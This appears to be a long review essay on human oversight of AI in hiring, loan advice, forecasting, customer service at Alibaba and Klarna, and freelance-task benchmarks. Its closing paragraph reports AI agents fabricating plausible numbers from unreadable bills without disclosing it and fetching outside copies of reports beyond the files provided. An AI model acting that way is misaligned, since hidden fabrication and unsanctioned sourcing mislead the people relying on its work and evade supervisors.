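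This is evidence that many exceptions were mistakes, but it doesn't prove bad judgement, because nobody randomly assigned managers to make more exceptions. A call centre with an unpleasant boss may lose staff quickly and have to hire whoever can start immediately. It would then have many exceptions and short stays, even if its hiring manager made the best choices available. Some exceptions may also not be overrides, because a green applicant who had already taken another job could look like someone the manager had rejected.

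Managers may also have wanted something other than long service. The researchers looked at firms that recorded workers' output and found no sign that managers were accepting shorter stays in exchange for higher productivity. But managers might have cared about politeness or willingness to work nights, which output figures don't measure.

The study compares managers who made many exceptions with managers who made fewer, and none of the locations hired by the test alone. It therefore supports making fewer exceptions but can't show that making none would be best. A few exceptions based on real knowledge could help even if the average exception does harm, as with the merchants who were right about new car parts but wrong about old ones.

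### Does human review reduce gender bias?

Companies also keep people in charge of hiring to catch unfair recommendations. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) examined this at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Recruiters there search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact people who might suit a vacancy. Since 2023, an algorithm has first shown them 100 recommended candidates, whom they can consider or ignore.

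The study covers 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. It measures gender balance with a parity ratio:

parity ratio = share of women's CVs selected / share of men's CVs selected

A ratio of 1 means women and men in the database were equally likely to be selected, and 0.8 means women were 20% less likely. For the AI-only result, Kaya and Bogers took as many names from the top of the AI's list for each vacancy as recruiters had contacted.

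| Who selected the candidates | Vacancies | Parity ratio |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 58,765 | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who ignored the AI's list | 21,695 | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who considered the AI's list | 37,070 | 0.854 |

Human review corrected some of the AI's imbalance. The best evidence comes from the 37,070 vacancies where recruiters considered the AI's list, because the AI and the recruiters were filling the same jobs. The ratio was 0.710 among the AI's top candidates and 0.791 among the candidates recruiters contacted from its list. Recruiters then searched for more people themselves, and the ratio among those they contacted was 0.876.

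Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have aimed for diversity, perhaps without realising it. But Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos and gender from recruiters, so they may instead have valued kinds of experience that the algorithm underrated. The algorithm may also have learned recruiters' habits from when they could still see names and photos.

It is much less certain that recruiters were fairer with the AI's list than without it. They decided for each vacancy whether to consider the list, so the two groups of vacancies could differ, and the AI's own results suggest they did. Its ratio was 0.710 where recruiters considered the list and 0.699 overall, which implies roughly 0.68 where they ignored it. That difference of about 0.03 can't come from the recruiters, and it is most of the 0.04 gap in the recruiters' results.

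A low ratio also doesn't prove discrimination. The main measure compares everyone in the database, whatever their occupation, so a month with many vacancies for electricians would lower it even if every choice were fair. But women were less likely than men to be contacted within 85% of job categories, so occupation probably doesn't explain the whole imbalance.

Jobindex doesn't learn whom employers hire, so the study can't show whether more balanced lists led to better hires. Vacancies with more balanced lists got a very slightly larger share of positive replies from candidates, so there was no sign that recruiters had balanced their lists by contacting people who didn't want the job.

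## Do customers and employees accept decisions more readily when a human has the last word?

Bank customers were more likely to follow AI-based investment advice when a banker had the final say, and people making forecasts were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm when they could adjust its output. But people sometimes prefer the algorithm, and in several of these experiments, the human involvement that raised acceptance either left accuracy unchanged or slightly reduced it.

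### A banker's name on an AI's advice

The bank experiment by Yang and colleagues is unusual because it measured both the quality of the advice and how customers responded to it. In 2021, one of Germany's largest savings banks was exploring whether to let customers invest in personal loans. The researchers trained a neural network on about a million past loans from an online lending platform to predict whether a borrower would default, using seven facts such as the borrower's income and the interest rate. Its predictions were right 73% of the time.

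Twenty-seven experienced bankers then assessed ten loans each, rating the risk from one to seven and recommending for or against investing. They could revise their answers after seeing the AI's risk rating. A correct recommendation could earn them ten euros. Seeing the rating raised the share of recommendations that matched the AI's from about 58% to 70%, but the bankers still overrode the AI on the other 30%.

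The bankers' final recommendations were 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.23). With only 27 bankers, the result is compatible with advice anywhere from about 8 points worse to about 2 points better than the AI's. That range is too wide to support Yang and colleagues' conclusion that human involvement did not compromise the quality of the advice. The bankers also saw only the seven facts that the AI used, so they had no extra information to help them beat it.

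In the second stage, research assistants approached customers visiting two branches. The analysis covers 130 of them. For each of ten loans, a customer had 100 euros to invest or keep, and decided once without advice and once with it. At least a tenth of participants would receive the real outcome of one of their decisions.

The researchers randomly varied the adviser. One group received the AI's advice, labelled as such. A second group received the bankers' advice and learned that a banker had worked with an AI but made the final decision. A third group received the same advice from the bankers with no mention of AI.

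Customers followed the advice 15.5 percentage points more often when it came from a banker with AI than when it came from AI alone. Where both groups received identical advice, the raw rates were 79.2% for a banker with AI and 68.3% for AI alone. Customers who thought the advice came from a banker alone followed it about five points more often than those advised by a banker with AI, but that difference could be due to chance. Customers therefore seem to have responded to the banker's involvement rather than to the idea that a banker and an AI work well together.

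### Did following the advice pay?

Yang and colleagues estimate that customers earned 45% more with advice from a banker with AI than from AI alone. The estimate depends on very few loans, so it is weak evidence that greater acceptance made customers better off.

The AI and the bankers gave different advice on six of the ten loans, in most cases only in the risk rating. The analysis gives each combination of loan and advice its own baseline, so those six loans can't reveal the effect of the adviser's label. The estimate therefore depends on the other four:

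| Loan | Risk rating | Advice | What the borrower did | Payoff from investing 100 euros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 2 (very low) | Invest | Repaid | 123 |
| Third | 1 (extremely low) | Invest | Repaid | 117 |
| Sixth | 6 (very high) | Don't invest | Defaulted | 0 |
| Seventh | 5 (high) | Don't invest | Defaulted | 0 |

The advice was right on all four loans, so customers who followed it more often were bound to do better. Across all ten loans, the AI and the bankers were each right only seven times. For example, both advised against the first loan, which would have turned 100 euros into 231, and recommended the fifth, which lost investors the whole 100 euros.

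The table also casts doubt on the finding that a banker matters more when an investment is risky. The banker's involvement raised advice-taking by 21.3 points for riskier loans and 9.4 points for safer ones, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. Yang and colleagues did not test whether the two effects differ. Both riskier loans in the table also came with advice not to invest, so customers may take a warning more seriously from a banker than from an AI. That would not mean a banker could persuade them to take a risk.

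The researchers also based the 45% on the logarithm of the payoff, so it isn't a rise in euros. The logarithm gives great weight to avoiding a total loss, so keeping 100 euros instead of losing them counts almost seven times as much as turning 100 euros into 200.

Measured in euros, the average payoff per loan across all three groups was 115.2 before customers received advice and 110.8 afterwards. The published details of the ten loans make it possible to work out what a customer would have earned by following a simple rule:

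| What the customer does | Average payoff per loan, in euros |
|---|---|
| Never invests | 100 |
| Follows all of the AI's advice | 107 |
| Follows all of the bankers' advice | 111 |
| Invests in every loan | 112 |

Ten loans are too few to judge an adviser by. Payoffs also varied less after the advice, which a cautious customer might value. But a bank that counted only how many customers followed the advice would have considered it a success without noticing that average payoffs fell.

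The general relationship is simple:

change in customers' average payoff = extra share who follow the advice × (payoff from following it − payoff from not following it)

Suppose a banker's involvement persuades another 15 customers in 100 to follow the advice. If following it leaves each of those 15 customers 20 euros better off than ignoring it, the average gain across all 100 is 3 euros, but if the advice is bad and following it costs them 20 euros each, the average loss is 3 euros. Yang and colleagues also warn that a human in the loop can lead customers to rely too much on poor advice.

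### Why a banker might be reassuring

Customers in both banker groups read that the banker's commission depended on giving advice in the customer's financial interest. The description of the AI, which earns no commission, contained no such promise. Some customers may have responded to this promise, not only to who gave the advice.

An online experiment in 2024 removed this difference. Yang and colleagues analysed the decisions of 87 German-speaking participants about the same ten loans. They all received the bankers' advice, whether the label named an AI or a banker with an AI, and learned that the adviser was right about 70% of the time. Participants followed the advice 7.1 percentage points more often when the label included a banker. That is less than half the effect in the bank, though the gap between the two results could be due to chance.

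Participants had expected a banker with an AI to be right 76% of the time, an AI alone 69% and a banker alone 65%, but these expectations did not explain who followed the advice. The researchers found more support for an explanation based on *emotional trust*, which they measured by asking how comfortable and content participants felt relying on the adviser. Among people who were unsure of their own decisions, those with a banker reported more emotional trust, and people with more emotional trust followed the advice more often. The adviser's perceived competence did not show this pattern.

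This evidence is suggestive but not strong. Participants answered the questions after making their decisions, so following the advice may have made them feel comfortable with the adviser, rather than the reverse. Taking emotional trust into account reduced the average effect of the banker only from 7.1 to 5.9 points, so most of the effect remains unexplained. If emotional trust does contribute, though, it helps explain why customers may accept bad advice from a banker they feel comfortable with.

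A real service would also differ from the bank experiment, in which customers believed they were getting one banker's advice but saw the most common answer among roughly 11 bankers for each loan. Taking the most common answer removes many individual mistakes. If 11 bankers were each right 60% of the time and made mistakes independently, the majority would be right about 75% of the time. The benefit would be smaller with real bankers who have all seen the same AI rating, because their mistakes are more alike. Still, the experiment doesn't show how customers would fare if each depended on a single banker.

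Customers were also investing money that the researchers had given them, and might treat their own savings differently. The AI was a simple model from 2021 that produced a rating and a recommendation. Current AI can explain its advice and answer questions, which might provide some of the comfort that customers got from a banker. But *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), a two-wave survey, found that people's acceptance of AI decisions had fallen, even though AI had become more familiar.

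### Do applicants want a human decision or a way to appeal?

Job seekers say they care a great deal about who makes the decision. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, showed 1,919 American job seekers pairs of imaginary hiring systems and asked which they would rather be evaluated by. Each person made eight choices. The researchers varied the systems' features at random to estimate how much each one influenced the choice.

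| Change to the hiring system | Rise in the chance that job seekers choose it |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI deciding alone | 28.7 points |
| AI screens applicants and a human decides among those who pass, instead of AI deciding alone | 25.7 points |
| The system wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants, not 30% | 28.5 points |
| Applicants can ask for a human review after a rejection | 15.6 points |
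| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 points |
| Applicants receive a meaningful explanation | 12.8 points |
| An independent organisation audits the system for bias | 6.8 points |

Job seekers valued having a human involved in the decision about as much as cutting wrongful rejections by two-thirds. Human involvement raised a system's chance of being chosen by 28.5 percentage points when the system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants, and by 23.9 points when it wrongly rejected 30%. Catching the AI's mistakes was probably not their main reason for wanting a human, since human involvement should then have mattered more to them when the system made more mistakes.

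Job seekers also valued a human decision almost as much when the AI had already screened out some applicants. In that arrangement, no person looks at the applications the AI rejects, so nobody can correct mistaken rejections. People may therefore want a human decision partly for its own sake, perhaps because it shows respect. Wang and colleagues note other possible explanations, such as that applicants may doubt an appeal would work at a company whose system makes many mistakes.

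In the table, the effects of the right to a human review after a rejection and the right to a human evaluation from the start add up to about 28 points, roughly the same as the effect of having a human decide every case. If the two effects can be added this way, an employer could automate the decision, offer both rights and be about as acceptable to applicants, while needing people only for applicants who asked for a human. The experiment did not test this trade-off directly.

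People made these choices on a screen, where they didn't have to wait for a human decision. When the recruitment firm in the Philippines let real applicants choose their interviewer, 78% picked the AI, although a recruiter still made the hiring decision. In the American survey, people rated their willingness to apply to employers that use AI in hiring at 3.24 out of 5, but their belief that the practice is legitimate at 2.85. An employer therefore can't assume that applicants approve of its system just because they keep applying.

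Whether the human decides or only supervises may also matter. Wang and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier lending experiment, in which adding a human supervisor did not affect how fair people thought the decision was. They suggest that their own participants responded more strongly because the description said who would decide. A company that moves the final say from a person to a supervised AI agent may therefore lose some acceptance, even if it tells people that a human is supervising.

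### When people are happy to rely on the AI

People often take AI advice seriously even when no human is behind it. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 employees with workplace pensions in South Korea to divide an imaginary pension balance among 11 products. Participants then saw either an aggressive or a conservative AI recommendation, and 81% changed their portfolios.

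About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into the final portfolios. If the aggressive recommendation had put 40 percentage points more into risky products, for instance, the people who received it would have ended up with about 15 points more in those products. The choice of recommendation therefore changed how much risk people took, but it made no detectable difference to their Sharpe ratios, which measure expected return per unit of risk. The experiment had no human adviser, so it can't show whether one would have been more persuasive.

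The wording of advice can matter more than the name attached to it. In *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), 285 American adults judged advice on eight financial decisions. The researchers kept the recommendation the same but varied its style and label separately, so advice written in an AI's style could carry an expert's name. Style had the strongest influence on how people judged the message and its safety, while the expert label mainly made the source seem more knowledgeable. The experiment measured opinions and intentions rather than actual investments. If real customers respond the same way, a company might gain more by improving how its AI writes than by adding an employee's name.

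Some people prefer an algorithm to a person. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) challenged the idea that distrust of algorithms is the norm. They observed that companies selling algorithmic advice often disguised it as the work of people. If customers like algorithms as much as this research suggests, some of these companies were hiding something that would have helped them sell.

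In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) offered participants a choice between predictions from a statistical model and from another person. Participants knew the two were equally accurate on average. Even when they had to accept the prediction unchanged, they chose the model 66% of the time.

Differences between this experiment and the bank experiment may explain their seemingly conflicting results. The human alternative in Sele and Chugunova's experiment was an anonymous stranger with no special training, while the bank's customers heard from a professional at their own bank. People may well trust an algorithm more than an amateur but less than a banker. Sele and Chugunova's participants were also predicting students' test scores and had no investment to lose.

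### Employees who can adjust the algorithm

Unlike a customer, who can only hope that somebody has checked the AI's work, an employee with the final say can change it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) is the classic study of how this control affects acceptance. Participants used nine facts about each of a set of American high school students to predict the student's percentile on a maths test. A student at the 70th percentile had done better than about 70% of the others.

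Participants could use their own predictions or a statistical model's, and they earned more for accurate predictions. They knew the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. The researchers randomly varied what participants could do with the model's predictions if they chose to use it.

| What participants could change | Chose the model, first experiment | Chose the model, second experiment |
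|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% | 47% |
| Any 10 of the 20 predictions | 73% | – |
| Every prediction, by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Every prediction, by up to 5 percentiles | – | 71% |
| Every prediction, by up to 2 percentiles | – | 68% |

Nearly as many people chose the model when they could move its predictions by two percentiles as when they could move them by ten, even though a two-percentile change can barely correct a typical error of 17.5. People seem to want some control but not to care much how much. In a further experiment, letting participants make small adjustments raised the share who chose the model's predictions from 46% to 69%, and the share who chose another person's from 21% to 41%. So people's reluctance to accept a prediction they can't change is not specific to algorithms.

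In a third experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues assigned 818 people to different levels of control for a first round of ten predictions. People who had to use the model unchanged were less satisfied than people who could adjust it. They were also more accurate than those who could adjust it freely. Before a second round, participants chose how to work, and the average errors were as follows:

| Method chosen for the second round | Average error in percentiles |
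|---|---|
| Model, with adjustments of up to 10 percentiles | 17.9 |
| Model, unchanged | 18.2 |
| Model, with unlimited adjustments | 20.3 |
| Own predictions only | 24.5 |

Limited adjustments did not measurably worsen the predictions, while unlimited ones made them about two percentiles worse. People chose their own method in this round, so careful people may have preferred some methods. But those who could adjust without limit did worse because they changed the model's predictions more.

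The value of letting employees adjust an algorithm depends on whether they can refuse to use it:

average error = share who use the model × their error + share who don't × their error

Figures combined from the second and third experiments give a rough comparison. If people can only use the model unchanged or not use it at all, 47% use it and the average error is about 21.5 percentiles. If they can adjust it by up to 10 percentiles, 71% use it and the error falls to about 19.8. If everyone has to use the model unchanged, the error is about 18.2. Giving people some control therefore helps a company whose staff would otherwise ignore the model, but not one that could let the model make the prediction, unless the staff have useful information the model lacks.

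Sele and Chugunova found the same trade-off in an experiment where participants couldn't rely on their own unaided predictions. Participants who could adjust the model's prediction chose the model 7 percentage points more often than those who couldn't. They also rated their confidence in the final predictions higher, at 48 out of 100 compared with 41. But their predictions were slightly less accurate, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles compared with 17.4. In the laboratory pricing experiment, the option to override also raised adoption but lowered profits.

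Participants were also less likely to correct the predictions that most needed it. They adjusted 60% of the predictions with the largest errors, compared with 64% of the others, and made smaller adjustments to them. Sele and Chugunova conclude that people failed to act as an emergency brake. But participants had little chance to succeed, because they saw the same facts as the model, and a student whose result is surprising given those facts will surprise a person too.

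### What happens at work

Most participants in these experiments were students or crowdworkers, with no career to protect and no long experience of the work, so employees may respond differently. Zara's managers, for example, could change every price the software recommended, and many still ignored its advice.

Kawaguchi's *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?* reports a field experiment at a company that operates drinks vending machines. Workers were generally reluctant to follow an algorithm's advice about which products to offer, but they became more willing when the algorithm took their own sales forecasts into account.

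This suggests that employees may accept an algorithm because it uses their knowledge, even if they don't change its final output. The car-parts merchants who corrected sales forecasts had a similar role. A company could therefore try asking employees for information before the AI decides, not only for approval afterwards. This might win their cooperation and give the model some of the information that only they have. The company would still have to check whether the forecasts improve the decisions, because people can like being consulted even when they have little to add.

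Greater trust can also cause employees to neglect what they know. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), 752 people acted as hiring managers and earned money for each correct decision about a candidate. They first decided alone, then made a final decision after seeing a language model's recommendation. In the second part, they also had a piece of information about each candidate that the AI lacked.

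Showing people the AI's reasoning increased their trust in it but made them use less of this private information. Explanations had the opposite effect in the lending experiments, perhaps because evaluators there could check them against a detailed file, while the hiring participants saw only a few facts. A company that judges its AI tool by how much employees trust it might not notice that they are using less of the knowledge that was the reason for giving them the final say.

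## What happens when AI agents act and humans only supervise?

Supervising an AI agent takes less of a person's time than making the final decision on every case, but it works only if the person notices problems early enough. In a large field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, routine customer-service chats were about 15% shorter with a supervised agent, but customers rated them 0.4 points lower on a five-point scale. The experiment compared the supervised agent with people working without an agent, so it doesn't show how the agent would have done unsupervised.

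### Alibaba's customer-service agent

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies Taobao, Alibaba's main online marketplace, where about 38,000 remote workers answer customers by chat, often several at once. In 2024 Alibaba introduced an agent based on a language model that identifies the customer's problem, asks follow-up questions and applies the same written procedures as the workers. Alibaba let it handle only standard requests, more than half of them about payments.

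From 15 to 31 August 2024, 302 randomly chosen workers supervised the agent's chats while answering all their other customers themselves. Another 345 workers answered all their customers without the agent. Supervisors could watch the agent's chats and take over at any time. Two programs also monitored each chat and passed it to the supervisor if either detected a problem. One checked for signs of frustration and the other for requests beyond the agent's abilities.

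The study covers 647 workers and 680,676 chats, but most of the chats did not involve the agent. The total includes chats from a two-week baseline period before the launch, and only about 6% of all chats were standard requests. The agent started roughly 11,500 chats.

The table shows how results changed for workers with the agent relative to workers without it over the same period. The duration figures are percentages converted from the study's logarithms, so they differ slightly from the figures in the study.

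| Chats | Duration | Repeat contacts within a week | Average rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard requests | −15.5% | +2.3 points, could be chance | −0.41 |
| All other requests | −1.8% | +0.2 points, could be chance | +0.09 |
| All chats together | −3.1% | +0.3 points, could be chance | +0.06, could be chance |

Customers came back about the same problem after 43% of all chats, which suggests that the first chat hadn't solved it. Wang, Zhu and colleagues conclude that the agent had little effect on these repeat contacts, but the evidence for standard requests is less reassuring. When they analysed the data by the hour instead of by the day, they found that repeat contacts rose by 2.5 percentage points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The agent may therefore have solved slightly fewer problems than people did.

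The lower ratings on standard requests hardly affected the company's overall average, because there were about 16 times as many other chats and their ratings rose a little. Customers rated only 17% of chats, so the ratings may not reflect what all customers thought.

### When taking over worked

People finished 65% of the chats the agent started. The next table compares each group of chats with similar chats a worker handled from the beginning.

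| How the chat went | Share of agent's chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent finished alone | 35% | −48% | −0.6 points, could be chance | −0.86 |
| Monitor reported a request the agent couldn't handle | 44% | +21% | +0.4 points, could be chance | −0.01, could be chance |
| Monitor reported an unhappy customer | 9% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Supervisor took over unprompted | 12% | +10% | −3.2 points, weak evidence | −0.52 |

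When a worker took over after a technical failure, quality returned to the level of an ordinary human chat, though the chat took longer. These failures usually appeared early, when the customer was still fairly calm, and the worker had an ordinary problem to solve. For example, a customer might ask about a payment and then also want to return the product.

Workers took over later in conversations with frustrated customers, because anger takes time to build and the monitor reacted only after the anger showed in customers' messages. By then, workers had to calm the customer as well as solve the original problem.

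Workers also put less effort into chats with unhappy customers after taking over. They sent an average of 8.9 messages in these chats, compared with 10.0 after a technical failure. A language model that graded the transcripts judged the workers proactive in 44% of the chats with unhappy customers and 58% of those with technical failures. They were about equally empathetic in both. Wang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that workers tried less hard because they saw little hope of winning these customers back. This differs from the better-known problem of reviewers who stop checking carefully because the AI is usually right.

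Lower effort is unlikely to be the main explanation, though, since one fewer message can hardly account for a rating almost a full point lower. A worker who joins late may also have fewer questions to ask, because the customer has already described the problem to the agent.

The comparison probably exaggerates the damage. The researchers matched chats on factors including the customer's first message, the type of problem and the worker's past record, so matched customers started out in a similar mood. But everyone in one group then became unhappy, while many of their matches presumably did not. Some of the unhappy customers would have become unhappy with a person too.

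Supervisors who took over without waiting for the frustration monitor did so earlier, and ratings fell by less. The earlier timing may explain the smaller drop, but supervisors may also have picked customers they thought they could still help. Alibaba could test whether timing matters by making the monitor more sensitive in a random half of chats.

### Lower ratings without a failure

About two-thirds of the fall in ratings came from chats that the agent finished alone, and only about a fifth from chats with unhappy customers. These estimates weight the rating effects in the table by each group's share of chats, which gives an average fall of about 0.45 points, close to the 0.41 in the randomised comparison. Even if supervisors had prevented any fall in ratings among unhappy customers, most of the overall fall would have remained.

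This is surprising because the chats that the agent finished alone should have been the easy ones. Neither the supervisor nor the monitors stepped in, and customers came back no more often than they did after chats with a human. Wang, Zhu and colleagues suspect that customers disliked how the agent communicated, not its solutions. If so, improving the agent's style might raise ratings more than closer supervision would.

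These chats are also the closest the study comes to full automation, but they aren't an AI-only arm because they exclude every case in which somebody saw a reason to take over. They therefore can't show how an unsupervised agent would have handled all the requests.

Supervision almost certainly helped with the technical failures, since the agent couldn't handle those requests and people handled them about as well as usual. To measure how much it helped overall, Alibaba would have had to disable human takeover in a random share of chats. It could have limited the harm by letting those customers ask for a person.

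Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, one of the researchers, says in Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* that "we are far from being able to automate customer service completely." The experiment supports that judgement for the agent Alibaba had in August 2024, but language models have improved a great deal since then. A newer agent would probably get fewer requests it couldn't handle, but it is harder to guess whether customers would like talking to it any better.

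### Why chats the agent never touched improved

Workers with the agent got slightly better ratings on the chats they handled alone. The agent seems to have freed some of their attention. During these chats, they switched to other chats less often and spent about six seconds less away from the conversation, out of an average of 213 seconds.

That change is small, and so was the gain in ratings, at 0.09 points when measured by the day and 0.06 by the hour. Random assignment makes it likely that the agent caused the gain, but how it did so is less certain because the researchers didn't vary workers' attention separately.

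Pay may have contributed. Taobao multiplied workers' pay for the chats they handled themselves by a quality bonus, while pay for standard requests seems to have depended only on the number of chats. Workers with a little time to spare therefore had a reason to spend it on customers whose ratings affected the bonus.

The number of chats that workers handled at once didn't change. In this experiment, the time the agent saved went partly into better service for other customers, not into doing the same work with fewer people. The study also doesn't report how many minutes supervisors spent on standard requests, so shorter chats alone don't show that wage costs fell.

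Supervisors may lose this benefit if the company makes supervision a separate job. Specialists might notice frustration sooner, but they would deal mostly with customers the AI had failed to help. Wang, Zhu and colleagues warn that this could exhaust them, and that people who only supervise could gradually lose the skills they need to take over.

### The assistant that came before the agent

A few months earlier, Alibaba had tested an AI assistant that let workers make the final decision. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. The assistant drafted a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a proposed solution at the start of a chat. The worker could send the draft with one click, edit it or ignore it. The trial ran for four weeks in January and February 2024 with 5,940 workers who had all been in the job for less than a year. Of these, 2,895 were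 randomly selected to have the assistant.

| | Drafting assistant | Supervised agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes to the customer | Worker, with AI drafts at the start | AI, until a worker takes over |
| Type of chat | After-sales problems such as refunds | Standard requests, mostly payments |
| Duration | −1.1% | −15.5% |
| Rating | +0.04 | −0.41 |
| Repeat contacts | No change within three days | +2.3 points within a week, could be chance |

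Customers were slightly happier when workers had the assistant and less happy when they dealt with the agent, but the agent saved far more time. The difference in satisfaction is consistent with people preferring to hear from a person. However, the two experiments involved different workers and requests, so they don't show what would have happened if workers had approved the agent's replies to the same customers.

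The assistant's effects look small partly because workers used its drafts in only about a fifth of chats. Ni and colleagues estimate that using a draft in every chat would shorten chats by about 4% and raise ratings by 0.18 points, at least for workers who use the tool when it is available.

Neither system reduced repeat contacts. Ni and colleagues point out that the assistant didn't change what workers were allowed to offer. If the rules don't permit a refund, the customer won't get one, even if the reply is faster and friendlier. The agent had the same limitation because it also followed written procedures. To reduce repeat contacts, a company may need to change its refund policy before changing who writes the messages.

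The effect also varied widely between workers. Among the fifth of workers with the lowest ratings before the trial, access to the assistant raised ratings by 0.81 points. Among the fifth with the highest, it lowered them by 0.28 points and increased repeat contacts by 0.9 percentage points. The assistant didn't even achieve augmentation for these top performers, who did better without AI.

They don't seem to have trusted the assistant too much, since they used its drafts less than anyone else. Their replies slowed after the assistant had finished its part of the chat, and they spent more time in other customers' chats. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted a routine that already worked well.

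Workers with unusually bad ratings one month tend to improve the next, and those with unusually good ratings tend to slip. This tendency may explain part of these large gains and losses if the comparison with other workers didn't fully account for it.

### What happened at Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, made one of the best-known attempts to move customer service to AI. In February 2024 it announced that its assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer-service chats. It said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents and satisfied customers as well as people did. It also said repeat enquiries had fallen by 25% and customers solved their problems in under two minutes instead of 11.

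In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people for flexible remote work so that customers could always reach a human.

Klarna brought people back only partially. Tuck School of Business describes this as Klarna scaling down its AI, but the company's own figures don't suggest that it used less. By November 2025, the assistant's reported workload had grown to the equivalent of 853 full-time agents, and Klarna said the assistant had saved it $60 million.

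Klarna measured the number and length of conversations, but its figures for agents replaced and money saved are estimates of what the same work would have required with people. The chief executive's remark about lower quality is a judgement, and Klarna didn't publish figures showing how far quality had fallen or whether the new recruits restored it.

Klarna's measurements are hard to interpret without a control group. If its assistant mostly answered easy questions, the two-minute chats would look fast next to an 11-minute average that included difficult ones. At Alibaba, where a control group handled the same kind of request, the time saved was about 15% and repeat contacts didn't fall. Klarna's experience shows that a company can automate most of its chats and still want people available, but not which mix of the two gave better results.

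### How often agents can finish a whole job

Many jobs take days, far longer than a customer-service chat. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 freelance projects, including architectural drawings, animations, product designs and data analysis. Professionals had already completed every project, taking 28.9 hours and charging $633 on average.

Each agent got the written brief and the files it needed, then worked without human help. Three people independently compared its work with the professional's, and the agent passed if most of them judged that a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good. The index is the percentage of projects that an agent passed.

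| Date | Best agent | Projects completed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The mid-2026 result comes from The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, and the latest one comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The best score rose about sixteenfold in 13 months. Other strong models were still well behind in November, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%. Evidence from 2025 that agents couldn't do such work is already out of date.

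The index leaves out much of what employees do. It has no projects that require talking to a client, working in a team or being physically present, and none whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. An agent that passed every project might still be a poor customer-service worker or project manager.

The human score is also 100% by definition, because each professional's finished work sets the standard. In practice, freelancers sometimes miss the deadline or deliver something unusable. The index doesn't measure how often that happens, so it may understate how well agents compare with the person a company would hire.

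A success rate of 41% makes human review more attractive to a company. The judges needed an average of 11.4 minutes per project, so one person could check 100 projects in about 19 hours. If 41 of them were good enough and each saved even one hour of human work, the company would save more time than it spent checking. A real client would need longer, though, because the judges had a professional's version to compare with the AI's work.

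AI wasn't yet a good substitute for these judges in mid-2026. According to The Decoder, an AI judge gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score almost three times too high. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows one way this can happen. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive bathroom picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model of the room was malformed, so a judge who looked only at the picture would have approved the work.

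Epoch AI, a research organisation, has tested AI agents on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the available points on average. A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

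These results are compatible with the rapid progress on freelance projects, because an agent can do most of a task and still leave something that a colleague has to fix before the company can use the work. In that case the colleague does part of the task as well as supervising it.

### What the 68.7% figure measures

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, 2025) compared four AI agent set-ups with 48 hired freelancers on the same 16 tasks, which covered data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The agents' success rates were 32.5 to 49.5% lower than the freelancers'. On tasks that both completed successfully, the agents took 88.3% less time.

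The study is also the source of a claim that combining people and agents improves efficiency by 68.7%. The number comes from one example, in which an agent failed a data-analysis task because it couldn't find the right files in the folders. A person then collected the files, and the agent did the analysis correctly, 68.7% faster than a person working alone. The figure doesn't compare human-AI teams with AI working alone.

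The figure therefore compares speed with that of an unaided person, on a task the agent had failed by itself. It shows that a little help at the right step can make a big difference, but not how much faster teams are in general. The person did one step of the task, left the rest to the agent, and had no final say over the finished work.

The same study gives only tentative support for the co-pilot model. Freelancers who used AI for individual steps worked 24.3% faster than those without AI, while those who let it do the whole task and then checked the output were 17.7% slower. But only about 12 of the 48 freelancers' recorded sessions involved AI, and only about three of those involved handing over the whole task. The freelancers also chose their own tools, and Wang, Shao and colleagues note that those who handed everything over tended to be less expert.

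The agents' errors are more informative than these percentages. When one agent couldn't read scanned bills, it made up plausible numbers and put them in a spreadsheet without mentioning the problem. Another couldn't extract figures from the company reports it was given, so it searched the web for other copies. A supervisor who watches only for crashes or complaints would miss both errors.

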